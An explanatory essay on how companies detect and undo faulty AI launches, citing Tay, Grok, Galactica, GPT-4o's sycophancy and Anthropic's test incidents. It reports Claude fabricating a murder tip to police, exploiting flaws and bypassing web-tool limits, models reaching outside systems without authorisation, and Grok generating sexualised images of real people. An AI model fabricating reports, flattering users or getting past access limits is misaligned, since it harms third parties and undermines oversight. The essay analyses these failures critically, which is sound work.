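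xAI said that it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. It deleted many of them, stopped Grok's written replies on X and removed the instructions. But the company never treated this as the end of the product. It presented a new version, Grok 4, the next day, and Grok was answering posts on X again within days. Screenshots of the old replies are still online, as they are for Tay.

Tay and Grok had similar faults on the same network, and their makers had a similar amount of time to react. Microsoft gave up on Tay, while xAI changed some of Grok's instructions and continued with it. xAI may have had a better idea of what to repair, and it at least published a more specific explanation than Microsoft ever did. The bigger difference was probably that Grok was central to xAI's business, whereas Tay was an experiment.

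Grok's image tool caused more serious harm. From late December 2025, users of X replied to photographs of women, and sometimes children, by asking Grok to show them in revealing clothes or nearly naked. Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The overall figure is equivalent to about 190 images a minute, almost twice Tay's total posting rate.

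The images were public, so anyone at X could have detected the fault immediately. On 9 January 2026 the company limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok temporarily. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

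Here the company delayed because it was reluctant to stop, not because the fault was hard to discover or the function was hard to switch off. The victims had no say in that decision, and many had never used Grok. X could delete the images from its own site, but not from the phones of people who had saved them.

### October 2026: an account wrongly taken offline

Automated systems can also do damage by blocking people. On 17 October 2026, Meta took down the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement, on the weekend of its national event. *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the removal a mistake the same day. Many users suspected political censorship.

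Stone gave a fuller explanation a day later. Someone had used a Claude tool with the account to read profiles, posts and hashtags, and reading activity had jumped about fourfold in short bursts. Meta's security systems wrongly flagged this activity as a bot's and took the account offline. A simple limit on the number of requests could have produced the same result, though Hutchinson treats the episode as a failure of AI.

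Meta detected this error within a day and could reverse the block, but it could not restore the hours of publicity the organisers had lost that weekend. It also could not sensibly have switched off the faulty system, because Instagram depends on such protections to keep out real bots. Meta would have to make them more accurate while they were running.

Hutchinson also counts X among the companies whose AI systems made serious mistakes that week, and writes that the mistakes helped spread misinformation. Some people who have already repeated a false post will not learn that it was deleted or corrected.

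### When an agent has already acted

Agents are harder to deal with because they can complete an action before anyone has read what they wrote. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that Claude made up an eyewitness account and submitted it through the site's form.

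Anthropic discovered this about two months later, according to *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026). *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after Claude had sent the tip. The police had not known about it. When they searched the website's records, they found that the tip had been marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

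The tip came from an internal test with no customers, so nobody had to consider withdrawing a product. Anthropic had full control of the test and every reason to stop it, but it could not have taken the form back, because it was on the police's computers. The spam filter, which Anthropic had no influence over, prevented any harm. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person.

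Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other actions of this kind. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the government agencies involved and said it would change its training. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That prevents further false tips from such tests, but it doesn't affect anything Claude had already sent.

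More serious cases had come to light that July, when Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the real internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

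Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had missed some transcripts. The company noticed them in August, while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

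A fault in an agent can stay hidden for a long time because people can't read all of its transcripts. Thousands of strangers read Tay's posts and told Microsoft what was wrong. But nobody outside Anthropic could read these transcripts, and there were too many for its employees to read. At one a minute, a person working 1,760 hours a year would need 87 years to read 9.2 million of them.

The amount of repair needed then depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed. Suppose a company's agent submits 2,000 forms a day and gets one in 1,000 badly wrong. If the company notices after 16 hours, it has one or two bad forms to correct. If it notices after 81 days, it has 162, perhaps with 162 different organisations. Some will have acted on the form, and others may have passed the information on. The company can switch off the agent just as quickly in both cases, but in the second it still has months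 of work to do afterwards.

A company can make an agent's mistakes easier to undo by having it prepare a form and wait for a person to send it. A person then reads the output before it affects the outside world, as with Galactica. But this removes much of the reason for using an agent, and a person who approves hundreds of forms a day will soon stop reading them carefully.

### What a staged release would have changed

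In a staged release, a company gives a system to a small group and lets in more people only if nothing serious goes wrong. Microsoft might have invited 500 people to talk to Tay in private messages for two weeks. If one person in 200 enjoys making trouble, the group would have included two or three troublemakers. They could easily have found "repeat after me", and each abusive reply would have reached only the person who asked for it. Microsoft could then have removed the command before Tay had 50,000 followers.

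Keeping the conversations private would have mattered more than limiting the number of users to 500. If the same 500 people had talked to Tay in public posts, two or three trolls could have produced enough screenshots for the same headlines.

Two weeks with 500 people would still have missed a lot. Lee Luda failed in public even though Scatter Lab had tested it for longer and on four times as many people. Testers who know that a company is watching may behave better, and they have no crowd to impress. A staged release would probably have prevented many of the dictated posts, but Tay might still have denied the Holocaust months later in reply to a stranger's question, though Zo stayed online after failures of that kind.

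A staged release can easily become a public launch, as happened with Bing Chat. Microsoft opened the preview to people in 169 countries, including journalists, and planned to expand it to millions within weeks. The waiting list gave Microsoft some control over how many people had access, but not over what the first users published.

For Galactica, the choice of first users would have mattered more. A hundred scientists asking about their own fields would soon have found invented references, as Michael Black did. Meta would then have learned from private reports, instead of a public row, how strongly scientists object to them. The scientists' questions would also have been more useful for training than those of visitors who asked about bears in space.

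If Meta had invited first-year students instead, the results might have been misleadingly good, because few of them would have known enough to doubt the text.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o. Before the April update, it gave the new version to a few users, who seemed to like it. Its automatic tests also looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched. It later called this "the wrong call". Users enjoy flattery, and a student may be pleased with a convincing false reference, so approval from a small group of users is weak evidence that a model is free of either fault.

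OpenAI has since promised to hold back a model for problems with its behaviour even if the measurements look good. It also plans to offer some versions first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.

Limiting the number of users does less to limit the harm from agents, because one user's agent can contact any number of outsiders. The false police tip involved no customers. It would make more sense to expand what an agent may do in stages, for example by letting it first read web pages, then fill in forms on imitation websites, and only then use real ones. Anthropic in effect moved its tests back a stage when it cut off web access.

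### Why the famous cases mislead

Tay and Galactica are a poor guide to how often a company can undo a faulty launch. People remember them because the faults were obvious and the companies withdrew them quickly. A launch with a hidden fault, or one that a company quietly left running, is much less likely to become well known.

Suppose 100 AI systems launch with faults. In 20 of them the fault shows on the first day, and the companies switch off 15. In the other 80 the fault takes months to show. By then people depend on the systems, and the companies switch off only eight, which brings the overall withdrawal rate to 23%. Now suppose newspapers report all 20 of the early failures but only ten of the slow ones, including one that ended in a withdrawal. A reader who collects these reports, all of them accurate, will find 16 withdrawals among 30 failures and conclude that companies withdraw about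 53% of faulty systems, more than twice the true rate.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The direction of the error is easier to predict, because a fault the public can see on the first day makes a better news story and takes less effort to stop.

The later cases do not correct this error, since they are also famous and were included because they were difficult in some way. They show that a company can control a system completely and still fail to undo its effects, but they do not show that this is common.

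Some faults may never be recorded. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery partly because it appeared over two days, so they could compare the chatbot with the previous week's version. If the model had been just as sycophantic from its first release, they would have had no such comparison, and OpenAI had no test for the problem. Likewise, Anthropic discovered the January incident only because it was preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator.

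To estimate how often companies can undo faulty launches, researchers would have to choose the launches before knowing how they turned out. They could take every public chatbot that opened in a given year, test each one for the same faults, and record what the company did about them and how long it took. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is closer to this method than the Tay and Galactica cases are, because it started from a whole collection of records instead of cases that had already caused trouble. But it covered one company's models, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as serious.
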